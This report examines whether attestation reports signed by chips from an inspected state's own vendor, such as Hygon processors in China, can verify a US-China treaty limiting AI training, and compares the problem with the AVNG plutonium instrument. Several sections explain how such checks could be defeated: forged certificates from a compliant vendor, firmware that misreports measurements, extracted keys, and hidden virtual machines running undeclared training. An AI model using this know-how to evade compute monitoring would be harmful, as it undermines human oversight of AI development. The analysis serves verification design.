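# What an attestation from the inspected state's own chip vendor can prove in treaty verification

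## How a chip attests to what it runs, and who has to believe it

In remote attestation, a computer chip signs a statement about the software loaded on it, so that someone far away can check what the machine runs without taking its operator's word. AMD, Intel and Nvidia build this feature into data-centre chips, mainly so that companies can rent computers from a cloud provider without exposing their data to it. Researchers studying how states could verify agreements on AI have taken up the feature because AI data centres hold secrets that no government wants to open to foreign inspectors, and a signed report looks like a way to show that the machines run only permitted software without revealing anything else.

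Suppose two rival states agree to limit the training of large AI models, and one offers attestation reports signed by the processors in its own data centres as proof that it complies. A company in that same state designed the processors, issued their signing keys and vouches for them. This is domestically rooted attestation, and the problem is that the proof depends on the word of a vendor based in the state being inspected (the inspected state). China is the obvious example, since it has a vendor, Hygon, whose processors sign such reports. But Chinese inspectors would face the same problem if the United States offered Beijing reports from Intel or Nvidia chips.

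No such agreement exists or seems close. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI risks, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, still calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

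### From the factory to the signed report

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives a plain account of the machinery. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the technical name for an enclave: a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Intel's older SGX design protects a single application in this way. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The chip encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves for the main memory and keeps the encryption key in registers that no software can read, so the operator sees only scrambled text. (Attackers with physical access have found ways round some of this protection.)

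At the factory, the vendor fuses a unique secret key into each chip. This key certifies the attestation keys that sign the chip's reports. Each chip also comes with a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given chip. Checking a certificate requires the signer's public key. The next certificate in the chain certifies that key, and so on up to the vendor's own top key. That key and the hardware it certifies are the root of trust, so believing any report means trusting both.

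When the machine starts, code in read-only memory runs first. Before it hands over control it computes a hash of the next piece of software, the bootloader. (A hash is a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anything in the input changes.) The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can do the same for the application. The chip folds each hash into a special register by a rule of the form

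r_new = H(r_old ‖ h),

where h is the hash of the component about to run, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can extend this register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The final number therefore depends on every component and on their order, and a program that loads late cannot wind the register back to hide what ran before it. This number is the measurement.

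A remote checker sends the chip an unpredictable random number, called a nonce. The chip puts the nonce into a report along with the measurement and details of its hardware and firmware, then signs the report with its attestation key. The checker can detect an old report because it contains the wrong nonce. The nonce shows when the chip signed the report, but the measurement may date from a start-up long before. The measurement identifies the software the machine loaded but doesn't show what that software has done since.

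To check a report, the checker follows the certificates up to the vendor's root key, which it has stored in advance, verifies the signature, compares the random number with the one it sent, and compares the measurement with a list of fingerprints of approved software. If all four checks succeed, it can release something of value. A common use is protecting an AI model, which the owner ships encrypted, sending the decryption key only to a device whose report passes. In *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for secure hardware, treats this conditional release as essential, because a checker that only files reports where nobody reads them has no effect on security. An inspecting state that receives reports as proof of compliance usually has no decryption key to withhold, so it can respond to a bad report only through diplomacy.

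### Who does what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is an Internet Engineering Task Force document that gives standard names to the parties involved in attestation and defines their roles without tying them to any maker's chip. It is informational and not binding, but its vocabulary is useful here because it separates jobs that ordinary talk about "trusted hardware" treats as one.

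| Role | What it does | Company renting a cloud server | State offering its own chips' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | Chip in the cloud provider's data centre | Chip in the inspected state's data centre |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester measures and signs properly | The chip's vendor, such as AMD or Intel | The inspected state's own vendor |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | The customer, or a service it chooses | The inspecting state, if it insists on doing this itself |
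| Relying party | Acts on the result | The customer | The inspecting state |

One organisation can hold several roles, so an inspecting state should be careful about which ones it gives up. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester takes its evidence to a verifier and then shows the relying party only the verdict, as a traveller shows a passport rather than a birth certificate. If the inspected state's vendor also ran the verifier, the inspecting state would see only the vendor's verdict on its own chip. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and either checks it or sends it to a verifier of its choosing. The inspecting state then no longer has to rely on the vendor's verifier, but it still has to rely on the endorser.

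In an AI data centre, processors and accelerators attest separately. The processor starts the machine and runs the operating system, while the accelerators (mostly graphics chips) do most of the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has its own identity key and certificate chain, and measures its own firmware. The processor's enclave can fetch the accelerator's report, set up an encrypted link to the accelerator and combine both reports for whoever asks. RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device, and the part that gathers the others' evidence the lead attester. The lead attester also describes how the whole machine fits together. The combined report therefore depends on the root of trust of every vendor involved, and on the lead attester's account of which parts are present.

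### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the check succeeds. The inspecting state then knows that somebody holding a key certified by the vendor signed this measurement after the random number went out. Without the certificate chain, Gloria Z points out, we would know only that "some key signed the hash". With the chain we know that the vendor put its name to the key. To get from there to "this data centre runs only the approved program" the inspecting state needs several further premises, and the cryptography supplies none of them:

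- The secret key exists only inside a genuine chip.
- That chip measures correctly and signs nothing that it has not measured.
- The approved fingerprint belongs to software that somebody has examined and found to do what its authors claim.
- The chips that answered are the ones that matter, and no others are doing the forbidden work elsewhere.

The first two premises depend on the vendor. The inspecting state can investigate the third by reading the source code and building the software itself. The fourth is a problem for any kind of inspection, because the procedure can't detect a chip that never reports.

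A vendor could cheat without a faulty chip. It could generate a pair of keys on an ordinary computer and issue a certificate that presents them as belonging to a processor in the declared data centre. When the random number arrived, the ordinary computer would sign it together with the approved measurement. All four checks run by the inspecting state's software would pass, because every signature would be valid, while the data centre could be training whatever its owners liked. A vendor could also ship chips whose firmware reports correctly until it receives some trigger. These would be harder to build, but inspectors would have real hardware to look at.

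Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge evidence if anyone compromises the process that puts keys into chips. They also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, writing that "Trust is a choice one makes about another system". The verifier's owner makes that choice by storing the manufacturer's root key. The choice is easy for a bank deciding which laptops to let onto its network, since the manufacturer has nothing to gain from deceiving it.

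The same choice is reasonable in cloud computing for a similar reason, since the customer worries about the cloud provider and a separate company made the chip. The Trusted Computing Group says that this separation makes collusion less likely, but concedes that it is weakening as cloud providers design their own chips. It adds that if a state compels a provider to run compromised software, the customer learns nothing useful from an unexplained fingerprint in the report. Domestically rooted attestation lacks this separation between the vendor and the party under suspicion from the start, at least if the government can make its vendor obey.

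### Certification and authentication

Nuclear arms control faced a similar problem decades earlier. An instrument that checks whether a closed container holds what its owner has declared must take a radiation measurement that may reveal classified information. The instrument therefore sits behind an information barrier, a set of hardware and procedures that releases only an agreed result, typically pass or fail. Each side then has its own reason to worry about the instrument.

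*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses *certification* for the process by which the inspected side becomes confident that the instrument will not leak that side's secrets. It uses *authentication* for the process by which the inspecting side becomes confident that the reading is true. Certification in this sense is unrelated to the certificates that chip vendors sign. The International Atomic Energy Agency has typically used *authentication* differently, to mean checking that data are valid, according to Kouzes and Fuller (2001) in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*.

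"Host" is also ambiguous. Arms-control papers call the inspected state the "host party" because inspectors travel to its facilities, while cloud engineers use "host" for a machine or company that runs other people's software. Here the host is the state on whose premises the machine stands. That is the inspected state when inspectors visit its data centre, and the inspecting state when someone brings a model there for testing.

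One instrument has to pass both processes because there is only one measurement to take, and either side can veto the design. An instrument that one side built alone will alarm the other. Even with a shared design, each side wants to be the last to handle the instrument before use, since whoever has it last could alter it. To get round this, MacArthur and colleagues propose that both parties develop the design together and that the inspected state then certify several identical copies. The inspecting state would pick one at random for use and at least one more to take home and examine as thoroughly as it likes. The spares would go into storage under joint seal, and the two sides would test the chosen copy together before the visit. If the copies are identical, what the inspecting state learns from the one it examined holds for the one in use. They admit that "the devil is in the details",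 chiefly in keeping track of every copy.

A signing chip from the inspected state's own vendor does poorly by these standards. MacArthur and colleagues want no "black boxes" from either side and no secret keys, but attestation relies on a secret key inside a sealed package. Kouzes and Fuller, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recommend hardware without unnecessary functions and with little or no operating system. They would sometimes choose an older processor over a newer, more powerful one because it is easier to examine. They also warn that testing how an instrument behaves cannot expose a "hidden switch", a hidden feature that acts only on a chosen signal. By the same reasoning, a chip's past correct reports do not show that its next one will be correct.

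Random selection would help against rigged chips, but by itself it does nothing about a report forged on another computer, because the forgery involves no chip that an inspector could select. The inspecting state would have to tie each report to hardware it had examined or drawn from the same batch. RFC 9334 allows this, since a verifier can store the keys of individual devices instead of the vendor's root key, after a security analysis of the device. If the vendor is under suspicion, that analysis would have to establish that the key was generated inside the chip and that nobody kept a copy. This would be hard to establish for a modern processor, and Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using enclaves in a treaty.

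If the chips come from the inspecting state's vendor instead, the inspecting state has little trouble believing the reports, but the inspected state has to worry about what foreign chips whose inner workings it can't check might do with its most valuable models.

### Whom the vendor answers to

The value of a report therefore depends on who relies on the claim, who gains if it is false, and whether whoever gains has power over the vendor. A company renting a cloud server relies on the claim that its data stay private. The cloud provider might gain from breaking that claim but normally has no hold over AMD or Intel, so the report is useful. When a state offers reports from its own vendor's chips as proof that it keeps a treaty, the inspecting state relies on the claim. The inspected state gains if the claim is false and can very probably give its vendor orders, so the report adds little to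 the government's own word.

The questions apply to each claim separately, because one machine can support several claims. If a foreign testing program runs on a Chinese processor, and China wants assurance that the program will not exfiltrate the weights of a Chinese model, then China is the relying party. It would choose a Chinese vendor for that purpose.

For the third question, it is enough that a government has power over the vendor; nobody has to show that the vendor has ever signed a false report. Washington already decides which Nvidia chips China may buy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November Bessent named the H200 as the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence. Ordering a false signature would go much further than stopping a sale, but a Chinese official asked to rely on Nvidia's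 root key could not rule it out, and an American official would have no better grounds for confidence in Hygon's.

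## Proving treaty compliance with reports signed by the inspected state's own vendor

Suppose an agreement between the United States and China caps the computing power that either country may use to train one model. A Chinese data centre whose servers contain Hygon processors declares a training run and several inference jobs, which run finished models for users. It sends Washington an attestation report for each declared job. The United States relies on these reports, but China gains if any of them is false, and Hygon is a Chinese company.

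In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this kind of signed record a workload certificate. It could attest that particular code and data produced a trained model, or that a particular model produced some text. A limited open-source version of the software already exists.

### What a Hygon processor signs

Hygon designs server processors and started out with technology licensed from AMD. Its CSV feature (China Security Virtualization) protects a whole virtual machine, as AMD's SEV-SNP does. According to an article on Alibaba Cloud's website, every Hygon processor has a unique built-in key and a certificate signed by Hygon, so Hygon holds the root of trust.

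When users start a CSV virtual machine, they give the processor's security module the software and the measurement they expect. The module computes the measurement itself and won't start the machine if the two differ. This protects cloud customers from a provider that might swap the software. In our data centre the customer and the provider are both Chinese, so the check doesn't protect Washington, which can rely only on the signed report.

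CSV has three versions. According to a white paper from OpenAnolis, a Chinese open-source operating system community, CSV1 encrypts the virtual machine's memory, CSV2 also encrypts its state, and CSV3 adds memory isolation. American inspectors should insist on CSV3, because the operator controls all the software underneath the virtual machine and may have a reason to tamper with it.

Docs.rs' *csv-rs*, a code library under Hygon's copyright, defines the report field by field. These are the fields that matter most to an inspecting state:

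| Field | What it holds | What an inspecting state would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge data | 64 bytes that the requester chooses | Confirm that the report is fresh |
| Launch digest | Measurement of the virtual machine at start-up | Compare it with the approved software |
| Policy | Rules under which the virtual machine runs | Reject settings that weaken protection |
| Firmware build | Version of the security firmware | Reject versions with known flaws |
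| Runtime registers 0 to 4 | Hashes recorded at start-up and afterwards | Check what happened after start-up |
| Signature | Signature over the other fields | Trace it to Hygon's root |

The firmware build and the runtime registers appear only in an extended report, which Hygon introduced with version 1.4 of its firmware interface. Register 0 always equals the launch digest, but the others can take further hashes while the virtual machine is running, so inspectors need not rely on the start-up measurement alone. In July 2025, the Hygon developer wojiaohanliyang asked in *Hygon*, a ticket on OpenAnolis's bug tracker, for support for these registers in CSV3 and its reports, so that a relying party could tell whether the virtual machine was behaving as expected.

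A training program could keep a history in the registers by adding the hash of each data file as it opens the file, and the hash of each checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model). The final values would commit China to one sequence of files and checkpoints, and inspectors could later ask to examine some of them. But a register holds only what the program sends to it, so American engineers would have to read the program's source code to be sure that it records everything.

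Gloria Z thinks an incomplete measurement is perhaps the most likely failure in systems of this kind. If the measurement leaves out a setting, an operator may be able to use that setting to change what a program does without changing the program itself. Two models that behave quite differently can also have the same hash, even if the hash function is sound, when the scheme doesn't fix the order of the model's numbers or takes the hash too early in loading.

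### Which Chinese AI accelerators can attest

So far the reports describe a virtual machine on a processor. The evidence that Chinese accelerators can sign reports of their own is thin.

Huawei makes the Ascend, the best-known Chinese accelerator. *Ascend-CC* (2024) presents a design that would let the chip attest to the model it has loaded and to each task it runs. Keys would sit in a security module on the chip, the model's provider would supply a signed sequence of the model's programs, and developers could keep using PyTorch. The design adds steps to the Ascend's firmware, which evidently lacked them at the time. Baker and colleagues list Huawei with Nvidia, Google and Graphcore among the chip designers that have either built confidential computing features or announced plans for them, which doesn't establish that Huawei has shipped any.

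Hygon also has an accelerator, the DCU, which the description of the *csv-rs* library mentions alongside CSV, but the report format published on Docs.rs has no field for an accelerator. Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification*, a manual page updated in December 2025, describes working attestation for QingTian enclaves, which run on the company's cloud servers. The certificate chain for these reports ends at a root certificate in the name of Huawei Technologies, valid for up to 30 years. The procedure covers the enclave but not any accelerator. Huawei both owns the machines and holds the root, so even an ordinary cloud customer has no separate vendor to rely on here.

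Chinese processors can therefore attest in 2026, but none of these documents establishes that a Chinese AI accelerator on sale does. A Hygon report could show that the approved program for the declared training run started on the processor and sent work to the accelerators. It couldn't show what firmware the accelerators were running, or whether they were also working on something else. Even if everyone trusted the vendor, the Chinese data centre could today offer signed evidence mainly about the processors, which do the least training.

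### A valid report for a computation that never ran

Despite the extra detail in a Hygon report, the vendor can forge one on an ordinary computer with a certified key, because whoever holds such a key can fill in every field. The forger copies in the American challenge and the approved launch digest, gives a current firmware build, and computes the register values that an honest run would have produced.

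For a training run, the forger would also want data files and checkpoints that match the registers, in case inspectors asked to see them. The inspectors could rerun a random stretch of the training and check whether one checkpoint leads to the next. Baker and colleagues include such reruns among their verification methods, although a cheater might be able to fake results in ways that a simple rerun misses. A successful rerun would give the inspectors the same evidence even if China had sent the hashes in an unsigned letter.

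The vendor can also change the chip's behaviour without moving the keys. A chip designer normally keeps the authority to sign firmware updates, so it could issue firmware that reports the approved digest regardless of what the machine had loaded. Inspectors could not detect the change from the build number in the report, because Hygon assigns the build numbers.

Issuing one false certificate might involve only a handful of staff with access to the signing system. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblowers as a useful independent check on an agreement, but how useful they are depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

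### Whether a state can make its vendor do this

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it (Article 7). Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to demand this help. Huawei has disputed the common reading that the law obliges companies to build backdoors. China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, forbids officials from demanding source code from commercial cryptography firms. But a vendor could sign a false certificate without handing over any source code, and a Chinese chip company seems unlikely to fight its own intelligence services over one.

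American law gives Washington narrower powers. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a secret court can order a company to provide technical help with surveillance and keep it secret. The All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders in support of their jurisdiction, comes closer to a power to force a signature. In 2016 a federal magistrate in California used it to order Apple to produce signed software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple publicly refused, a judge in New York rejected a similar request, and the government dropped the California case after finding another way into the phone. No higher court decided whether the government can compel a company to sign.

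None of these laws mentions attestation or treaties, so whether they would cover a forged report is open to interpretation. An American vendor clearly has a better chance of resisting than a Chinese one. This would reassure Beijing only modestly, because it would never hear about a vendor that quietly obeyed an order or agreed to forge a report without one.

A state can also control a vendor without legal orders by owning it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, drawing on an internal CIA history, reported that the CIA and West Germany's BND had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported later in 2020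 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993. Most employees did not know, apparently including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran held for nine months on suspicion of spying.

The Crypto AG case shows that a state can control a security vendor for decades while its customers keep buying. It is not evidence that Hygon or any American chip company has done anything similar, and Crypto's owners were reading messages rather than forging signatures. Customers chose Crypto partly because Switzerland was neutral, so a vendor from a third country isn't automatically safe. An inspecting state that accepts Hygon's root takes a more obvious risk than Crypto's customers did, because it already knows which government the vendor answers to.

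### How far a valid report should change an inspector's mind

A worked example shows how much depends on the vendor. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Let p be the chance, before any report arrives, that the inspected state is cheating. Let h be the chance that an honest state produces a valid report when asked, and c the chance that a cheating state does. After a valid report, the chance of cheating is

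p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·h).

Suppose p = 10% and h = 99%, where h is below 100% to allow for an occasional broken machine. If the state commands the vendor, a cheater can nearly always obtain a valid report, so let c = 95%. If the vendor is independent, the cheater has to break into a chip, so let c = 5%.

| | Cheater can get a valid report 95% of the time | Cheater can get a valid report 5% of the time |
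|---|---|---|
| Chance of cheating before the report | 10% | 10% |
| After a valid report | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| After a failure to produce one | 36% | 91% |

When the state commands the vendor, a valid report should barely change an inspector's estimate of whether the state is complying. The size of the change depends on the ratio of c, the probability that a cheating state produces such a report, to h, the probability that an honest state does, and here the two are almost equal. The signature may be mathematically valid in both cases. Collecting more reports wouldn't help much, since a state that can forge one can probably forge them all.

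The bottom row is less obvious. In the left-hand column, inspectors can still learn something from a failure to produce a report, because an honest state would rarely fail. They learn less than it seems, though, because a state that can forge reports at will won't often fail by accident, and if it does fail, the most likely cause may well be a broken server.

The 5% figure is probably too low even for an independent vendor. Baker and colleagues recount that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. These products mostly defend against dishonest cloud staff, not against a government that owns the building. Gloria Z thinks such a government could extract keys relatively easily by tapping the chip's memory connection. Each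 successful attack on the hardware raises c and brings the values in the right-hand column closer to those in the left-hand column.

### What honest reports leave out

Even if Hygon is honest, its chips measure correctly and the keys never leave them, a report covers only the virtual machine that produced it, which is sealed off from its neighbours. The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines, could start another one on the same server and run a different model there. Gloria Z points out that inspectors could see every accelerator apparently busy with permitted work while a small share of the computing power went to other work.

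She estimates how small that share could be in a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each doing 10^15 operations per second, which is about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Together they do 10^19 operations per second, and 1% of that is 10^17. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, includes a "strict threshold" of 10^24 operations. At 1% of the data centre's speed, reaching it would take 10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, which she rounds to about 100.

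That assumes the accelerators run at full speed. Real training runs fall well short of it, so the table also has a column at 40% of peak, again as an illustration.

| Hidden share of a 10,000-accelerator data centre | Days to reach 10^24 operations at peak speed | Days at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 | 58 |
| 1% | 116 | 289 |
| 0.3% | 386 | 965 |

To be sure that the data centre performs fewer than 10^24 hidden operations in a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3% of its capacity if the hidden work ran at peak speed, or all but 0.8% if it ran at 40% of peak. This would be harder in a larger data centre, because the same hidden run in one with 100,000 accelerators would take up only a tenth of that share.

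This loophole is serious for a strict treaty but tolerable for one aimed only at the largest models. Baker and colleagues aim to detect work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A hidden run on the equivalent of a hundred chips for four months falls well below that, and they accept that many of their methods would miss it. Yet the same run would violate a limit of 10^24 operations.

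An honest vendor could add features that let attestation prove more. Baker and colleagues suggest firmware that logs every job and that nobody can switch off, along with a hardware counter that advances whenever a chip runs without approved firmware. Inspectors could also send queries at random moments that a chip can answer in time only if the approved firmware is still running. Hygon would have to build all of these features, so an inspecting state would have to trust it with more.

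Chips in an undeclared building are a separate problem because they never receive an attestation request. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would start with physical inspection. Countries would declare their data centres, inspectors would count the chips, and cameras would show if any were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this is technically feasible now but politically hard. Having chips report their own location would need less access, but they estimate that this is at least two years away. They also warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could remove that chip and make another pose as it.

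### An American data centre under Chinese inspection

The technical evidence is better when the United States offers the reports and China checks them. AMD processors and Nvidia accelerators both sign reports, so China would receive signed statements about the hardware that does the training as well as the processor that directs it.

All of this evidence traces back to American companies. According to *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the key used to sign reports. The study also notes that the measurement in such a report typically covers only the virtual firmware that loads first. Chinese inspectors would have to insist on an added feature, measured direct boot, to measure later parts of the system.

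Nvidia's chain has five certificates, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system. The accelerator supplies two, and Nvidia's driver software supplies the rest, including the root. The checker discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own stored copy, so that a tampered driver can't substitute a false one. This is a sensible precaution for a cloud customer, but it doesn't help China, because the stored copy is also Nvidia's certificate.

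Washington would need the help of both AMD and Nvidia to forge a complete set of reports. More people might then reveal the forgery, and lawyers at both companies might object. China would face the same difficulty with a Hygon processor and a Huawei accelerator. This obstacle is weak when one government has power over both companies.

Chinese officials have made clear that they don't take Nvidia's word. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to Chinese customers. Nvidia said its chips contain no backdoors. OpenAnolis reports in its white paper that Chinese policies on domestic technology and data security create demand for enclaves whose root of trust China controls.

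### What verification researchers recommend

Researchers who have written about AI verification are wary of relying on reports signed by the inspected state's own vendor, though they differ on whether engineering could fix the problem. Gloria Z writes that relying exclusively on vendors headquartered in the same country is "likely unacceptable". Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars to get round an agreement, and think existing chips are probably not secure enough. They think more secure chips would take at least two more years, and both sides would still need confidence that nobody had built in a backdoor. Baker and colleagues plan for a government that coordinates chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against the inspecting state. They list untrusted supply chains among the main obstacles to on-chip verification, "especially for hypothetical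 U.S.-China verification".

Baker and colleagues think that an inspecting state might eventually accept chips from a vendor it distrusts. The vendor would disclose its design, and inspectors would search it for backdoors. They would then take a random sample of finished chips, strip away the layers one at a time, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the images with the disclosed design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so this would be slow unless many laboratories worked in parallel or inspectors examined only the security module. Inspectors would also have to read the chip's earliest start-up code directly from the silicon, because malicious code at that stage could misreport itself. Finally, the vendor would lose its usual authority to approve firmware. Its key might be revoked and approval handed to the inspecting state.

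That still leaves the signing keys, which Gloria Z calls the hardest part of the technology to accept. One possible remedy is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny accidental differences between chips. The factory then doesn't need to generate a key and load it into the chip, so it has no copy to misuse. Inspectors who stored each chip's public key would no longer need the vendor's certificates, but they would still need to examine the circuit to be sure it worked as its designer claimed.

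Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences object in *CCxTrust* that today's enclaves leave users dependent on the manufacturer's root certificate. Their prototype adds a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip, to an AMD server and produces a joint report from both. An authority under the owner's control issues the servers' certificates. In a treaty, the data centre's owner is the party under suspicion, so this would help only if the second chip came from the inspecting state or from someone it trusted. A further step would be to pair processors from both sides.

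Any remedy that requires new accelerators would also mean replacing those already installed. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia has sold many more chips since. Partly for this reason, they give as much attention to separate devices attached to existing machines, such as taps on the network cables between servers and meters on the power supply. Both sides would examine these devices before use, and the devices could be far simpler than an AI chip.

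## The AVNG, a Russian-built instrument for verifying Russian plutonium

Russia and the United States developed the AVNG (attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays) to check sealed containers of plutonium without showing anyone the detailed measurements. VNIIEF, a Russian state nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it to measure Russian plutonium. The laboratory was at least as close to the inspected state as Hygon is, and Russian and American scientists spent more than ten years on ways to make the instrument's readings believable despite that closeness.

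### The Trilateral Initiative

The AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on a way to put surplus weapons material under permanent international monitoring. Neither government could let IAEA inspectors see the raw measurements, because some of the material still had classified shapes or compositions and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

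*The Trilateral Initiative*, a history by Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of ambition that the participants considered. The lowest covered only unclassified material, and the highest would have followed warheads from the moment they left their missiles. They chose the second level, which accepts classified plutonium without trying to establish that it came from a warhead. They also assumed that a country could gain a strategic advantage by diverting about 1% of the monitored stock, and based their sampling plans on that figure.

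Russia, the United States and the IAEA found it hard to agree on who should supply the equipment. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains that if the IAEA supplied it, Russia or the United States would examine each instrument by secret methods, and might reject one without giving a reason or even returning it. The three parties therefore decided to design, build and test the equipment together. They hadn't finished when the Bush and Putin governments ended the Initiative in 2002. In a later talk, summarised in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, Shea still listed the authentication of instruments among the unresolved problems.

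Los Alamos and VNIIEF continued the work under a contract between the two laboratories, with American money. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, written at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Luke (2010) assumes that the inspected state will supply the instrument even when both sides have designed it, because any equipment at its nuclear sites must meet their safety and security rules. The owner of a data centre could make the same argument about hardware that foreigners want to plug into its servers.

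### Three questions about a sealed container

The AVNG tested whether a container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons plutonium, and whether the plutonium weighed more than 2 kilograms. It showed each result with a red or green lamp.

A gamma-ray detector dealt with the first two questions. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the relative strength of the lines from the two isotopes gives their ratio. To measure the weight, the instrument counted neutrons with 164 helium-3 tubes surrounding the container. Plutonium-240 undergoes spontaneous fission far more often than plutonium-239, so the neutron count mainly indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. The instrument needs the isotope ratio to work out the total. For example, one test source weighed 1 kilogram and was 17.2% plutonium-240, or 172 grams.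 If the instrument had used the 6.6% found in the weapons-grade sources, it would have calculated a weight of 172 / 0.066 grams, or about 2.6 kilograms, and lit the wrong lamp.

Russia considered the exact ratio and weight secret, so an information barrier stood between the detectors and the lamps. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG* (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues) describes a shielded room that contained everything except the operator's panel. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) summarises the joint specification, which called for software on memory chips that nobody could rewrite. The specification banned hard drives and allowed classified readings only in memory that empties when the power goes off. A separate circuit would cut the power if anyone opened the system during a secret measurement.

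### Reasons to believe the lamps

American observers needed some way to tell the AVNG from a box that lit three green lamps for anything put inside it. Such a box would have satisfied Russian security officers.

The American team knew the AVNG's design because American, Russian and IAEA experts had agreed the specification, and the American and Russian teams met twice a year and held monthly conference calls in the project's early years. By the time of the demonstration, the American team recognised every component, according to Thron, MacArthur and colleagues in *AVNG Authentication Features*. Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues (2005) report in *Progress of the AVNG System* that the gamma detector came from the American firm ORTEC and that the Russians had adapted analysis programs from Livermore and Los Alamos. Los Alamos had to export the measuring equipment before VNIIEF could finish the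 work. VNIIEF built the custom electronics from off-the-shelf modules, each with one clear function, and used a simple open-source operating system called eCos.

The AVNG also had two modes. In the secure mode, only the lamps showed results. In the open mode, an external monitor also displayed the gamma spectrum, the neutron results and the calculated values, so observers could follow how the instrument reached its results. VNIIEF cut grooves into the containers that held unclassified test plutonium, and the instrument would enter the open mode only if optical sensors detected the grooves.

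Tests in the open mode would be worthless if the instrument could calculate differently in the secure mode. To prevent this, the designers used two computers. The control computer read the sensors that showed whether a container was secret. The measurement computer ran the detectors and the analysis. It could send results to the control computer but receive nothing from it, so it carried out the same steps whether or not the container was secret.

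This blocked one way of cheating, but the measurement computer still had the readings. A dishonest program could have recognized the test items by their known weights and ratios, calculated honestly for those and reported green for everything else. Observers could rule this out only by checking the software, which is one reason the specification kept the code as short as possible. Langner and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that the unclassified items available for testing may be quite unlike the secret ones.

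The test plutonium was Russian too. The Mayak plant made the sources, and a second Russian institute measured them using three methods, one based on the heat they gave off. American scientists checked that institute's data and agreed with the certified values. The institute sealed the sources in containers, and staff at Sarov checked the seals before measuring the sources. The American side was therefore relying on Russian measurements of Russian material, although a forger would have had to make three independent kinds of measurement agree.

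### The demonstration in June 2009

The demonstration at Sarov lasted three days. The instrument and the plutonium stayed in a secure area while the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, connected by telephone. Russian operators took measurements each morning while a video camera recorded continuously. Each afternoon the Americans watched the recording with Russian experts on hand to answer questions.

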